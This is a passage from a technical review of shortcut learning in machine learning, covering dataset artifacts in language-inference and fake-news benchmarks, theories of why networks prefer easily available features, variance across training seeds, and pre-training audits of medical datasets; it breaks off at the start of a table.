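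The models answered "entailment" almost every time. If they had only been confused by the grammar and guessed, they would have scored 50%. But every word of a HANS hypothesis appears in its premise, so HANS alone can't rule out that the models would answer "entailment" for any short, unfamiliar sentence. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier evidence that makes this less likely. In 2018, Naik and colleagues added "and true is true" to existing hypotheses, which reduces the overlap without changing the correct label, and they also found signs that models were using an overlap rule.

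People could solve the HANS examples. Three linguists got 97% right, and online participants got 76%. The online participants did about equally well whether the rules gave the right or wrong answer. BERT could also learn to solve them. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs of the same types as those in HANS to the MultiNLI training data, BERT did very well on HANS and slightly better on MultiNLI. But it did not always learn the general principle. In one experiment, the added pairs included passive premises only with hypotheses that didn't follow from them. BERT then got every passive premise with a hypothesis that did follow wrong, apparently because it had learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means "not entailed".

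Pairs with complete overlap make up only about 0.6% of MultiNLI's training set, so the models may have learned the rule partly from the many other pairs in which most words overlap. McCoy and colleagues did not count those pairs.

### Balancing the cue words

In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a model reads a claim and a reason for it, then chooses which of two warrants, or assumptions, links the reason to the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The wrong one is that they all do, which would make the reason support the opposite claim.

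Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found that BERT scored 77% on an argument comprehension task in the best of 20 training runs, close to the 80% average for people without training. The high score was suspicious because the task requires knowledge about the world, and BERT had only 1,210 training examples to learn it from.

They looked for words that appear in only one of an item's two warrants. A word's coverage is the share of items in which this happens, and its productivity is the share of those items in which the warrant with the word is correct. For "not", coverage was 64% and productivity 61% over the whole dataset. In the test set, its productivity was 52%. A model that always chose the warrant with "not" and guessed on the remaining items would score about 60% on the training set and 52% on the test set, so this word alone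 can't explain BERT's result.

But there were many other cues. BERT's best run on the warrants alone, with no argument to match them to, scored 71%. Adding the reason raised this to 75%, and adding the claim instead raised it to 73%. Niven and Kao added these gains of four and two points to the 71% and concluded that cues account for all of the 77%. This calculation is weak because it compares the best runs of different models, and because the reason might have helped because BERT used it as intended.

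Their second experiment is much more convincing. If the claim about Google is negated, the right warrant becomes wrong and the wrong one becomes right. Niven and Kao made a copy of every item with the claim negated and tested BERT on the originals and copies together. Each warrant is now right once and wrong once, so a model that uses only the warrants will get exactly one item of each pair right. BERT averaged 50.4%, and its best run scored 53.3%.

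The task's creators had nearly found this. They had built a training set in the same way, and models trained on it did no better than guessing on the original test set. They suggested that the items might be too similar for their simple models to tell apart.

Even balanced data can contain a shortcut. Niven and Kao also trained BERT on items with reversed claims, and it did better than chance on the balanced test. They attribute this to patterns that span the claim and the warrant, which a baseline given only the warrants can't detect.

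### Language models as writers and test-takers

The artifacts remain when language models replace the human workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave three language models the SNLI workers' instructions and a third of the captions in the training set. They then fine-tuned BERT and trained a naive Bayes classifier on the hypotheses alone. Naive Bayes counts how often each word occurs with each label and combines the counts.

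| Who wrote the hypotheses | Naive Bayes (%) | BERT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI workers | 64 | 72 |
| Mistral 7b | 80 | 86 |
| Llama-2 70b | 85 | 91 |
| GPT-4 | 92 | 96 |

Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source and found the labels mostly correct, agreeing with 94% of GPT-4's and 93% of SNLI's. But the models' hypotheses were far more repetitive than the workers'. More than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth, contain the phrase "swimming in a pool". Words from the instructions also became cues to the label. "Sitting" and "couch", from the example with the dogs, indicated contradiction in Mistral's hypotheses.

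Large language models can also exploit artifacts without any training on the dataset. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four models from 2023 with a partial-input baseline that left out the question. It used three popular multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (academic and professional subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text). The prompts contained between 5 and 25 solved examples, also without questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than it would have by always choosing the most common answer letter. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, for Llama-2 on HellaSwag, where it chose the right ending out of four 58.5% of the time. People wrote HellaSwag's right endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may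 reveal the answer.

Balepur and colleagues tested three other explanations for the results. One was that the models had memorized the tests. To check this, the researchers gave them the questions with the choices left blank or with the right answer repeated four times. A model that remembered the answer's letter could still give it, but the scores rarely exceeded the baseline.

The models might also have judged each choice by its own wording. On ARC and MMLU, they did worse when given one choice at a time than when given all four together, so they were probably comparing the choices as well. Given three odd numbers and one even number, for example, a model might choose the even one.

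Finally, a model might work out the missing question. Balepur and colleagues asked models to write a question that fits the four choices and then answer it. This worked about as well as answering from the choices directly. For Llama-2 on ARC, they examined 43 cases in which the model had chosen the right answer and written a question that one of the choices answered. In 42% of these, its question meant the same as the original. Because they selected the cases for success, this is weak evidence of how often it happens overall. But reconstructing a question from its answers takes knowledge of the subject, unlike noticing the word "nobody". A good score on partial input is therefore weaker evidence of a shortcut for a model with broad knowledge than it was for fastText.

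### Texts that give away their source or date

Two audits from 2026 examine texts that were not written for a benchmark. The cues in these texts come from where and when people wrote them.

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular collection for training fake-news detectors. It has 21,417 real articles, all from the news agency Reuters, and 23,481 from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Researchers often report scores above 0.98 on it in F1, a measure that reaches 1 only when a detector flags every fake article and no real ones. Verma found three obvious leaks:

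- The real and fake articles have different subject labels, such as "politicsNews" for real articles and "politics" for fake ones. A classifier that got only this label and none of the text had an F1 of 1.000.
- The tag "(Reuters)" appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones.
- After a random split, 19% of the test articles also appear word for word in the training set.

Removing all three leaks lowered the F1 of a simple word-counting classifier only from 0.994 to 0.981. Verma then deleted the 1,000 words with the most weight, and the classifier still scored 0.926. The deleted words included "said" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of agency reports, and "video" and "image", typical of web pages. The cue is a newsroom's whole style, which can't be removed by deleting a list of words.

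Verma next trained classifiers on some subjects and tested them on others. Fake articles were much rarer in this test set, which lowers F1 by itself, so Verma also calculated F1 on samples with the original proportion of fakes. By this measure, the best word-counting classifier fell from 0.99 to 0.94. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fell from 0.999 to 0.69, although it had scored higher on the random split. It scored 0.9995 on held-out articles from the training subjects, so testing on those subjects alone would not have revealed the problem.

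On LIAR, a set of short political statements rated by fact-checkers, all the classifiers had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5. None was as accurate as labelling every statement true. The difference in text length weakens this evidence, because LIAR's statements average 18 words and the news articles average 415. Classifiers may also be unable to do well from wording alone, since checking a claim generally takes evidence from outside the text. If so, the input contains hardly any core feature for a model to use.

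Software that predicts court decisions should use only what people knew before the decision, but researchers usually have only the written judgment, whose author already knew the result. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, studied 33,158 claims from UK Employment Tribunal judgments. They gave classifiers a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts, which a language model had extracted from the judgment. The classifiers had to predict whether the claimant had won, lost or had some other outcome.

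Their main classifier used 5,000 three-word phrases and scored 62.3 out of 100 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes. Law PhD students given the same summaries scored about 51. The researchers then had the language model DeepSeek mark phrases that might reveal the outcome, such as "claimant failed to". It marked 200 of the 5,000, or 4%.

| How the classifier used the 200 marked phrases | Macro-F1 |
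|---|---|
| Training and testing with all 5,000 phrases | 62.3 |
| Training and testing with only the 200 | 56.1 |
| Training with all phrases, testing without the 200 | 60.9 |
| Training and testing without the 200 | 61.6 |

The marked phrases alone are enough for nearly all of the classifier's performance, but removing them before training lowers that performance by less than one point. Watson and colleagues conclude that the remaining text contains genuine legal evidence. It may also contain revealing phrases that DeepSeek missed, just as the news articles still revealed their source after Verma removed the Reuters tag.

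The list of marked phrases is uncertain. A law professor and a PhD candidate who classified a sample of 30 phrases agreed on 73% of them, and DeepSeek agreed with the professor on only 53%. One marked phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the name of a common type of claim about unpaid wages. The type of claim is known before the decision, and claimants may win some types more often than others, so some of the 56.1 may come from legitimate evidence.

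### What the instructions and a word count would have shown

Someone who read the SNLI instructions could have predicted that contradictions would often contain negations and that neutral hypotheses would often mention a purpose. Hypotheses written by language models support this, because different writers given the same instructions produced similar cues. Proebsting and Poliak trained a BERT classifier only on the workers' hypotheses, and it correctly labelled 88% of GPT-4's hypotheses, compared with 72% of new hypotheses from the workers.

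Counting words would have shown how serious the problem was. Naive Bayes, which is essentially a table of word counts by label, reached 64% on SNLI from the hypotheses alone, compared with 72% for BERT and about 33% for guessing. Most of what the hypotheses reveal about the label was therefore visible in the word counts. Gururangan and colleagues and Poliak and colleagues published their results three years after SNLI's release, but Naive Bayes was in use long before the corpus existed.

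McCoy and colleagues used counts of the words that two sentences share to predict how the models would fail. Counting shared words is almost as easy as tabulating words by label, but someone has to think of comparing the sentences first. The table will list "nobody" even if no one suspects that word.

Asking where the texts came from would have been enough to reveal the shortcuts in the news articles and the court judgments. Reuters supplied all the real articles, and the tribunals wrote their judgments after deciding the cases. The same question would have raised doubts about HellaSwag, because humans wrote its right answers and a machine wrote the wrong ones.

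The argument task is the exception, because a simple classifier would have revealed only a fairly small flaw in the dataset. One that averages word vectors, trained on the warrants alone, got 57% right on average and 61% in its best run, where guessing gives 50%. BERT reached 71% from the same warrants, so the cues were much more useful to a stronger model than anyone would have expected from a word count or simple classifier.

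## Does the training data decide which feature a network will use?

When several features predict the label, a network can score well with any of them. Which one it learns to use depends partly on how reliable each feature is in the training data, but also on how easily the network can extract each feature from the input, on its initial weights, and on chance.

### Predictivity and availability

Researchers who work with photographs can rarely control how reliable a feature is and how easy it is to pick up. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, therefore generated artificial data in which they could set both. (Hermann had also led the 2019 study of how cropping affects shape bias.)

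Each artificial example starts with two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut feature. "Shortcut" here only means the feature that is easier to pick up and no more reliable, since artificial data have no outside world in which it could fail. Both numbers tend to be positive when the label is +1 and negative when it is −1. A feature's predictivity ρ is the probability that its number z has the same sign as the label y:

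ρ = P(sign(z) = y) = Φ(μ)

Here z varies around +μ or −μ with a standard deviation of 1, and Φ(μ) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below μ. A predictivity of 90% requires a μ of 1.28, and 85% requires 1.04.

The network doesn't receive these two numbers. It receives a list of 100 numbers that mixes them:

x = α_s · w_s · z_s + α_c · w_c · z_c

The subscripts stand for shortcut and core. Each w is a random direction of length 1, and each α is an amplification that sets how much of the input a feature takes up. Amplifying a feature by a factor of 64 adds no information, because a classifier could undo it by dividing by 64. The researchers also varied nesting, the number of layers of a random network that a feature passes through before it reaches the input. A classifier has to undo those layers to recover the feature. Amplification and nesting both change a feature's availability,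 which is whatever makes a network more likely to use the feature than its predictivity would justify.

In one setting, the core feature had a predictivity of 90%, and the shortcut had a predictivity of 85% and was amplified by a factor of 64. Within each class, the two features had a correlation of 0.6. These settings determine the best possible rule. Before amplification, it gives the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut. It is right 90.7% of the time, compared with 90% for the core feature alone, so the shortcut adds less than one percentage point of accuracy.

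To find out what a trained network used, the researchers tested it on 900 combinations of the two features, half of which pointed to different labels. They measured how closely its answers followed the sign of each feature, from 0 for no relation to 1 for perfect agreement. Reliance is the agreement with the shortcut minus the agreement with the core feature, and the result they report is:

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

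The standard network, which had eight layers, relied more on the amplified feature when both features had a predictivity of 90%, although the optimal classifier would use them equally. With enough amplification, it also relied more than it should have on a shortcut that was less reliable than the core feature.

A positive bias doesn't always mean that a network relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature. When the shortcut's predictivity is 85% and the core feature's is 90%, the optimal classifier's reliance is about −0.67, so a network relies more on the shortcut only if its bias is above 0.67. One plotted network had a bias of 0.53. If it was trained with these predictivities, it used the two features about equally, which is still far from optimal.

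### What makes the bias larger

In the setting with 64-fold amplification, networks with more layers had a larger shortcut bias. Hermann and colleagues also found a larger bias in nonlinear networks than in linear ones, with predictivities of 90% and an amplification of 32. Most networks are nonlinear because they apply a step such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, after each layer. Without such steps, even a deep network is linear, meaning it can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs.

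The nesting experiment gave both features the same amplification but passed the core feature through more random layers. The networks relied too much on the feature with fewer layers to undo. This is a form of simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple functions even when a more complicated one would predict better. Hermann and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2020 study by Hermann and Lampinen, in which networks sometimes relied on a feature linearly related to the label even though a nonlinearly related feature was more predictive.

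The researchers then replaced the lists of numbers with pictures. Each picture showed a circle and a square at random positions, and the colour of each shape encoded the value of one feature. They made the circle, which encoded the shortcut, up to five times as large as the square. A ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, relied more on the circle as its area grew, although both features had a predictivity of 90%. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network relied too much on it even when it was the less predictive of the two.

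### Birds and their backgrounds

In many photographs, the background covers more pixels than the object, so the circle experiment offers an explanation for networks' reliance on backgrounds. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, had measured this reliance using a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. Models could classify pictures that contained only backgrounds. To find out whether they also use the background when the object is visible, the researchers cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds:

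background gap = accuracy with backgrounds from the same class − accuracy with backgrounds from random classes

Both sets of pictures contain pasted objects, so traces of the editing can't explain the gap. Comparing the pasted pictures with the original photographs would not have ruled out that explanation.

Another possible edit keeps the object and replaces the scene, but a plain background may disturb a network too. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) tests objects on plain black, plain white and random noise in which coarse patterns are stronger than fine ones, so its results need not depend on any one unnatural background.

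Waterbirds is a dataset built for studying this problem. Its makers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of land or water. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have a watery background and 95% of the landbirds have a land background. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, took a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet, trained it further on Waterbirds and got these averages over five runs:

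| Bird | Background | Classified correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 99.4 |
| Landbird | Water | 76.0 |
| Waterbird | Water | 92.7 |
| Waterbird | Land | 47.2 |

The unusual background lowered accuracy by 23 points for landbirds and 46 points for waterbirds. Landbirds make up 78% of the training pictures, so training also favored the answer "landbird" when the evidence was mixed.

Hermann and colleagues made versions of Waterbirds in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time and the background predicted it at varying rates. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would have for an optimal classifier. This is a demanding comparison, because a network trained from scratch on about 1,200 pictures may not have learned to recognize the birds well. If so, the background would have helped it predict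 the label.

Their conclusion that the background is more available than the bird only gives the excess reliance a name, because availability is by definition whatever predictivity doesn't explain. Their next experiment is more informative. They enlarged the bird in the training pictures, or removed patches of the background, turned it grey, blurred it or added noise to it. All these changes made the networks rely more on the bird. Someone could measure the background's area or the amount of colour in it before training, so the data could confirm or contradict explanations based on them.

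### The neural tangent kernel

A training step that improves a network's output for one picture also changes its output for others. The neural tangent kernel is a table with an entry for every pair of training pictures, which measures how much a small step on one changes the output for the other. The entry is large if the two pictures affect the network's weights in similar ways.

The table has eigenvectors, which are patterns of outputs over the whole training set. One pattern might be high for every picture with water in it and low for every picture without. Each pattern has an eigenvalue λ that determines how fast the network learns it:

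error along direction i at time t = exp(−ηλ_i t) · error along direction i at the start

Here η is the learning rate, and each direction is one of the patterns. If two directions have eigenvalues of 10 and 1, at ηt = 0.3 the remaining errors are exp(−3), or 5%, and exp(−0.3), or 74%. If training stopped there, the network would have learned almost all of the first pattern and about a quarter of the second. With ten times as much training, the second pattern's error would also fall to 5%.

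This rule assumes a squared-error loss, which is the squared difference between output and label, and a kernel that stays fixed during training, which is true only for extremely wide networks. Under these assumptions, the network eventually fits every pattern in its training set, so the rule explains which features it learns first but not which ones determine its answers to new inputs.

Hermann and colleagues used the kernel to compare amplified features in networks with a single hidden layer. They proved that amplification creates no bias in a linear network. With ReLU, the network depends more on whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and μ. In the setting with 64-fold amplification, this product is about 66 for the shortcut and 1.28 for the core feature. An amplification of 1.24 would have been enough to make the network depend more on the shortcut.

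The proof relies on an approximation of the ReLU kernel and assumes that examples within a class hardly differ. It also compares the network's sensitivity to the two features using successive derivatives, and a difference appears only in the ninth derivative. The result therefore predicts the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size.

### Shortcuts as the largest eigenvalues

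Lim and colleagues found that even a linear network favours some features if the training examples form clusters of unequal size. In Waterbirds, the large clusters would be birds on their usual backgrounds and the small ones birds on unusual backgrounds. The formulas are simplest when the centres of the clusters all have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other:

λ_k = v + π_k and weight_k = π_k / (v + π_k)

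Here π_k is cluster k's share of the examples and v is the average variance within clusters. The weight is how strongly the trained network responds to cluster k's direction. The correct output for a cluster is 1 or −1, depending on its label. The table shows the formulas' results for two clusters with 45% of the examples each and two with 5% each.

| | 45% cluster | 5% cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue, no variance | 0.45 | 0.05 |
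| Final weight, no variance | 1 | 1 |
| Eigenvalue, variance 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Final weight, variance 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.20 |

Without variance, the network learns the large clusters nine times as fast as the small ones but eventually responds equally to both. With variance, the unequal influence remains after training. In this example, the network would misclassify about 6% of the examples in the large clusters and 33% in the small ones, or 9% overall. With equal weights, it would misclassify 13% in every cluster. The unequal weights therefore produce fewer errors on a test set from the same source, and any method that finds the best linear fit will arrive at them.

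This doesn't contradict the proof that linear networks have no availability bias. That proof is about amplifying a feature, which doesn't change how useful it is, whereas the size of a cluster does affect how much a classifier gains by classifying that cluster correctly.

Lim and colleagues found that networks took shortcuts even when trained with a squared-error loss or with a penalty on large outputs, so cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, can't be the only cause. Other researchers had attributed shortcut learning mainly to cross-entropy, which keeps decreasing as a network becomes more confident in its correct answers.

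To test their account on real networks, they defined availability as the alignment between a labelling and the directions with large eigenvalues:

availability = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² · ‖K‖)

Here K is the kernel, ‖K‖ is its overall size, and g is a list with +1 or −1 for each example. They computed it for 500 training pictures at a time and compared the true labels with "shortcut labels". The results agree with the theory, but they are weaker than they seem:

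- The researchers chose the shortcut labels by looking at a trained network's answers on the test set. In Waterbirds, a picture counted as "waterbird" only if it showed a waterbird on water. This differs from the true labels only for waterbirds on land, and the network called 52.8% of those landbirds, barely more than half.
- At one checkpoint during training with cross-entropy, the shortcut labels' availability on Waterbirds was higher by 0.015, with a spread of 0.045 between runs. With squared error, the gap was 0.018 and the spread 0.008, which is much clearer.
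- Availability rose when the shortcut agreed with the true labels more often. The measure therefore doesn't separate availability from predictivity, as the artificial data of Hermann and colleagues did.

The measure also failed when several shortcuts competed. Lim and colleagues made the birds 40% smaller and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. The network first learned to call every bird a landbird, because most of them were. It later learned to use the background, which then matched its test answers better than the true labels did. But the background had a lower availability than the true labels throughout, so ranking features by this measure would have missed the one the network came to rely on most.

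### What could the theory predict before training?

The rule about amplification and μ can be applied without a trained network, but someone would first have to list the candidate features, measure how well each predicts the label, and work out how much of the input each takes up. For a watermark, the last step might mean counting pixels. A hospital's image-processing software affects every pixel, so it is unclear what its amplification would be.

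The kernel requires less advance knowledge because it is calculated from the network and the examples, without a list of features. Lim and colleagues mapped the pixels that mattered for each direction in a small network. For directions with large eigenvalues, the maps highlighted a patch that had been added to pictures of digits, and the background in Waterbirds. Someone could calculate the kernel of an untrained network and look for unexpected regions in such maps. As with SpRAy, a person would still have to judge the regions. A prediction based on the initial kernel could also be wrong because the kernel changes during training.

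The starting weights also matter. Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to tell dogs from cats using pictures in which 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. A network trained from scratch relied mainly on colour, but one already trained on ImageNet, which contains many dogs and cats, relied mainly on which animal was shown. In the pretrained network, the true labels had higher availability than colour from the beginning. Both networks had the same architecture and training pictures, so these could not have determined which feature the network would use.

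Developers can test the starting weights if they know which features to look for. In Hermann and Lampinen's study, when two features in an image were equally predictive, the network usually favoured the one that a linear classifier could decode more accurately from its activations before training.

### One hundred versions of BERT

Even with the same pretrained weights and training examples, the outcome can vary widely. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MultiNLI, changing only the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. The table shows accuracy on MultiNLI's development set and on the HANS test pairs for which rules about overlapping words give the wrong answer.

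| | Lowest (%) | Average (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS: subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| HANS: extra phrase such as "behind the manager" | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| HANS: passive premise | 0 | 1 | 4 |

On average, two of the 100 models gave the same answer to 93% of MultiNLI items. But some models distinguished "the doctor visited the lawyer" from "the lawyer visited the doctor" about two thirds of the time, and others never did. The single BERT model in the earlier HANS study never got these pairs right, which was within the normal range.

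Part of any difference between runs comes from the particular items in the test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) estimates this part from 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of a smaller and a larger BERT on a paraphrase task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on an unlimited supply of test items. For the larger model, the corresponding figures were 2.24 and 2.08. The choice of test items can't explain the HANS results. With 1,000 examples of each type of pair, it would produce a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points, but the standard deviation for pairs with swapped subjects and objects was 17 points.

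McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many different solutions that fit the data equally well. A 2022 study by Juneja and colleagues, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this. Juneja and colleagues tried to move gradually from one model's weights to another's without raising the training error. This worked when both models did well on the overlap pairs or both did badly, but not when one did well and the other did badly.

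Some failures hardly varied between runs. No model got more than 4% of the passive pairs right, so the setup that all 100 models shared was enough to produce that failure. The number of counterexamples in the training data may explain some of this pattern. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen's counts for MultiNLI imply that 189 pairs contradict only the general word-overlap rule, 58 contradict the rule about complete clauses, and 14 contradict the rule about unbroken stretches but not the one about clauses. The models' average accuracies on the matching HANS categories were 28%, 13% and 5%, and accuracy varied most between runs for the first category and least for the last. This is weak evidence, because three categories would fall into the same order as the counts one time in six by chance.

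### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on data from the same source as the training data. They contrast this with a structural failure, in which a model must use a spurious correlation to get the best possible score on such data. Surgical ink may be an example of structural failure, because a doctor's decision to mark a mole can depend on information that isn't in the picture. Models trained in the same way should all have the same flaw if the failure is structural. When the problem is underspecified, training may produce a good model, but we can't use the test score to tell it from the others.

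The paper's simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The rate is 0.3 per day both when β = 1.3 and D = 1 and when β = 0.4 and D = 10. The early data can't distinguish these cases, but by the model's equations about 3% of the population would be infected at the peak in the first case and 40% in the second.

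The researchers then looked for the same problem in neural networks. They trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million pictures. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across networks in brackets. ObjectNet contains everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

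| Test pictures | ResNet-50 (%) | BiT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast altered | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Brightness altered | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The networks differed much more on pixelated pictures than on ordinary ones, and their ImageNet scores didn't predict which would do better. But all 50 ResNets did badly. Pixelation lowered their scores by 56 points on average, while the standard deviation between them was 2.4. Most of this failure therefore comes from the data, architecture and training method they shared. The seed made only a modest difference here, but a much larger one on the swapped sentences in HANS.

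D'Amour and colleagues also trained five BERT models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each 20 times. In one task, the model had to decide whom a pronoun referred to. The wording was enough to determine the answer, but a model could also use stereotypes about which jobs men and women do. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the standard test. To measure their use of the shortcut, the researchers checked how closely each model's preference for "he" or "she" followed the actual share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and had almost no relation to accuracy.

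Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained BERT tended to have similar correlations. A developer who downloads a pretrained model may therefore inherit a stronger or weaker tendency to use this shortcut, which no inspection of the fine-tuning data would reveal. Because seeds also differ, the result of a test like HANS applies only to the model tested, and a model retrained on the same data would need to be tested again.

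## What can be found by examining the data before training?

Inspecting the data can show which features would help a network that used them, but not which ones a particular network will use, because two networks trained on the same data can end up using different features. Researchers have started the search for useful features from attributes recorded for each item, from the words in the texts, and from samples alone.

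### Auditing recorded attributes

Many datasets include attributes of each item, such as the patient's age, the clinic or the year. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a procedure that ranks these attributes by their risk of becoming shortcuts. Several of the same researchers had tested an earlier version in *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023). Both versions treat an attribute as risky if it helps to predict the label (utility) and a network can recover it from the input (detectability).

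Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, measured in bits, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. In the made-up collection of 1,000 pictures, half show horses, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Among the tagged pictures 90% show horses, and among the untagged ones 10% do. The remaining uncertainty is the same in both cases:

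H(Y | A) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469

The tag's utility is therefore 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. This calculation needs only the table of counts, but detectability requires a probe model:

1. Divide the dataset into several parts.
2. Train a network on all parts but one to predict the attribute from the input, for example the clinic from the picture.
3. Apply it to the part left out, and repeat until every item has a prediction from a network that wasn't trained on it.
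4. Calculate the mutual information between the predicted and the recorded values.

Drenkow and colleagues' audit comes before the diagnostic model is trained, but for images it uses a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet.

### When to condition on the label

A probe can seem to detect something that isn't in the picture. Suppose someone erased every tag from the horse collection but kept the list of pictures that used to have one. A probe trained on that list could learn to recognize horses and predict a tag for each one, and it would be right 90% of the time.

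Pavlak and colleagues ran this experiment with pictures of skin lesions. They invented an attribute that correlated with malignancy and left the pictures unchanged. When the correlation was reasonably strong, networks predicted the invented attribute well above chance.

The remedy is to condition on the label, which means measuring detectability separately for each label. G-AUDIT trains one probe on the horse pictures and another on the rest. Recognizing a horse doesn't help a probe when either all or none of its pictures contain one, so neither probe can predict the erased tags. Pavlak and colleagues used a single network for both labels and corrected for the label afterwards, when calculating the mutual information. The result for their non-existent attribute was then indistinguishable from zero.

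Conditioning on the label makes sense when the label affects the input, as a disease affects an X-ray, but it can mislead when the input helps determine the label. Drenkow and colleagues give the example of patients who may die from an injury or a disease. Even if injuries and the disease are unrelated in general, among patients who died, those without an injury are more likely to have had the disease. A probe trained only on patients who died could therefore predict injuries from signs of disease. For this kind of data, G-AUDIT trains one probe on all the examples.

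Someone has to decide which case applies, and for some texts it isn't obvious. Drenkow and colleagues tried both versions on 5,201 passages from medical records and found fairly small differences.

### What the audit found in skin pictures

The main image test used ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 magnified pictures of skin lesions, with "malignant" and "benign" as the labels. The last column gives the probe's F1, averaged over the attribute's categories.

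| Attribute | Utility | Detectability | Probe's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 | 0.952 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 | 0.918 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 | 0.510 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 | 0.292 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 | 0.288 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 | 0.736 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 | 0.538 |

Drenkow and colleagues adjusted these utilities for chance and for the number of categories, so they are not in bits and can't be compared with the horse tag's 0.531. They did this because raw mutual information favours attributes with many values. For example, a file number unique to each picture would determine every label but would be useless for predicting the labels of new pictures.

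Year, image height and image width rank above age, sex and skin colour. An image's size has nothing to do with cancer, but it can indicate which camera or clinic produced the picture. Age ranks lower mostly because it is less detectable, since it has about two thirds of the year's utility. Age is also a legitimate consideration in diagnosing skin cancer, but the numbers alone can't distinguish it from the year on that basis. Drenkow and colleagues leave it to someone who knows the field to decide which attributes are legitimate.

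The F1 column shows why the paper doesn't simply report the probe's accuracy. Sex has a higher F1 than image width, but guessing sex already works fairly well because it has only two common values.

The earlier audit used a related collection, HAM10000, whose images came from two sites. Pavlak and colleagues ranked image source as the greatest concern, ahead of skin colour, rulers and surgical ink, which researchers had already studied as a possible melanoma shortcut.

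A highly ranked attribute can be correlated with lower-ranked ones. In two of three tasks on the medical records, the clinical specialty had more utility than the patient's race or sex. But all the patients in obstetrics and gynaecology were female, and about 95% of those in paediatrics were Black, so a model that used the specialty could still treat patients differently by race or sex.

The list of attributes can also omit whether information is missing. Drenkow and colleagues excluded skin images with incomplete records. In their audit of 34,386 intensive care patients, a missing temperature was among the easiest attributes to detect, because the data recorded it as a negative number.

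### Do high-ranking attributes become shortcuts?

Pavlak and colleagues tested their ranking by adding artificial marks to the HAM10000 images. They trained diagnostic networks on 36 combinations of mark and correlation with the label, then measured how much AUROC fell when that correlation changed. The audit classified 32 combinations as visible. The other four all involved very light image compression, which had no measurable effect on the diagnostic networks either. Among marks with equal utility, the more detectable ones tended to cause larger drops in AUROC, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.80.

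This is good evidence that the two measures have some predictive value, at least for marks the researchers added themselves and for one family of networks. The pneumonia experiment by Zech and colleagues allows a second check on real images. The hospital should have been equally detectable in all five of their datasets. Only its utility varied, and the pneumonia rates are enough to calculate it.

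| Pneumonia rates at the two hospitals | Utility of the hospital (bits) | AUROC lost on outside X-rays |
|---|---|---|
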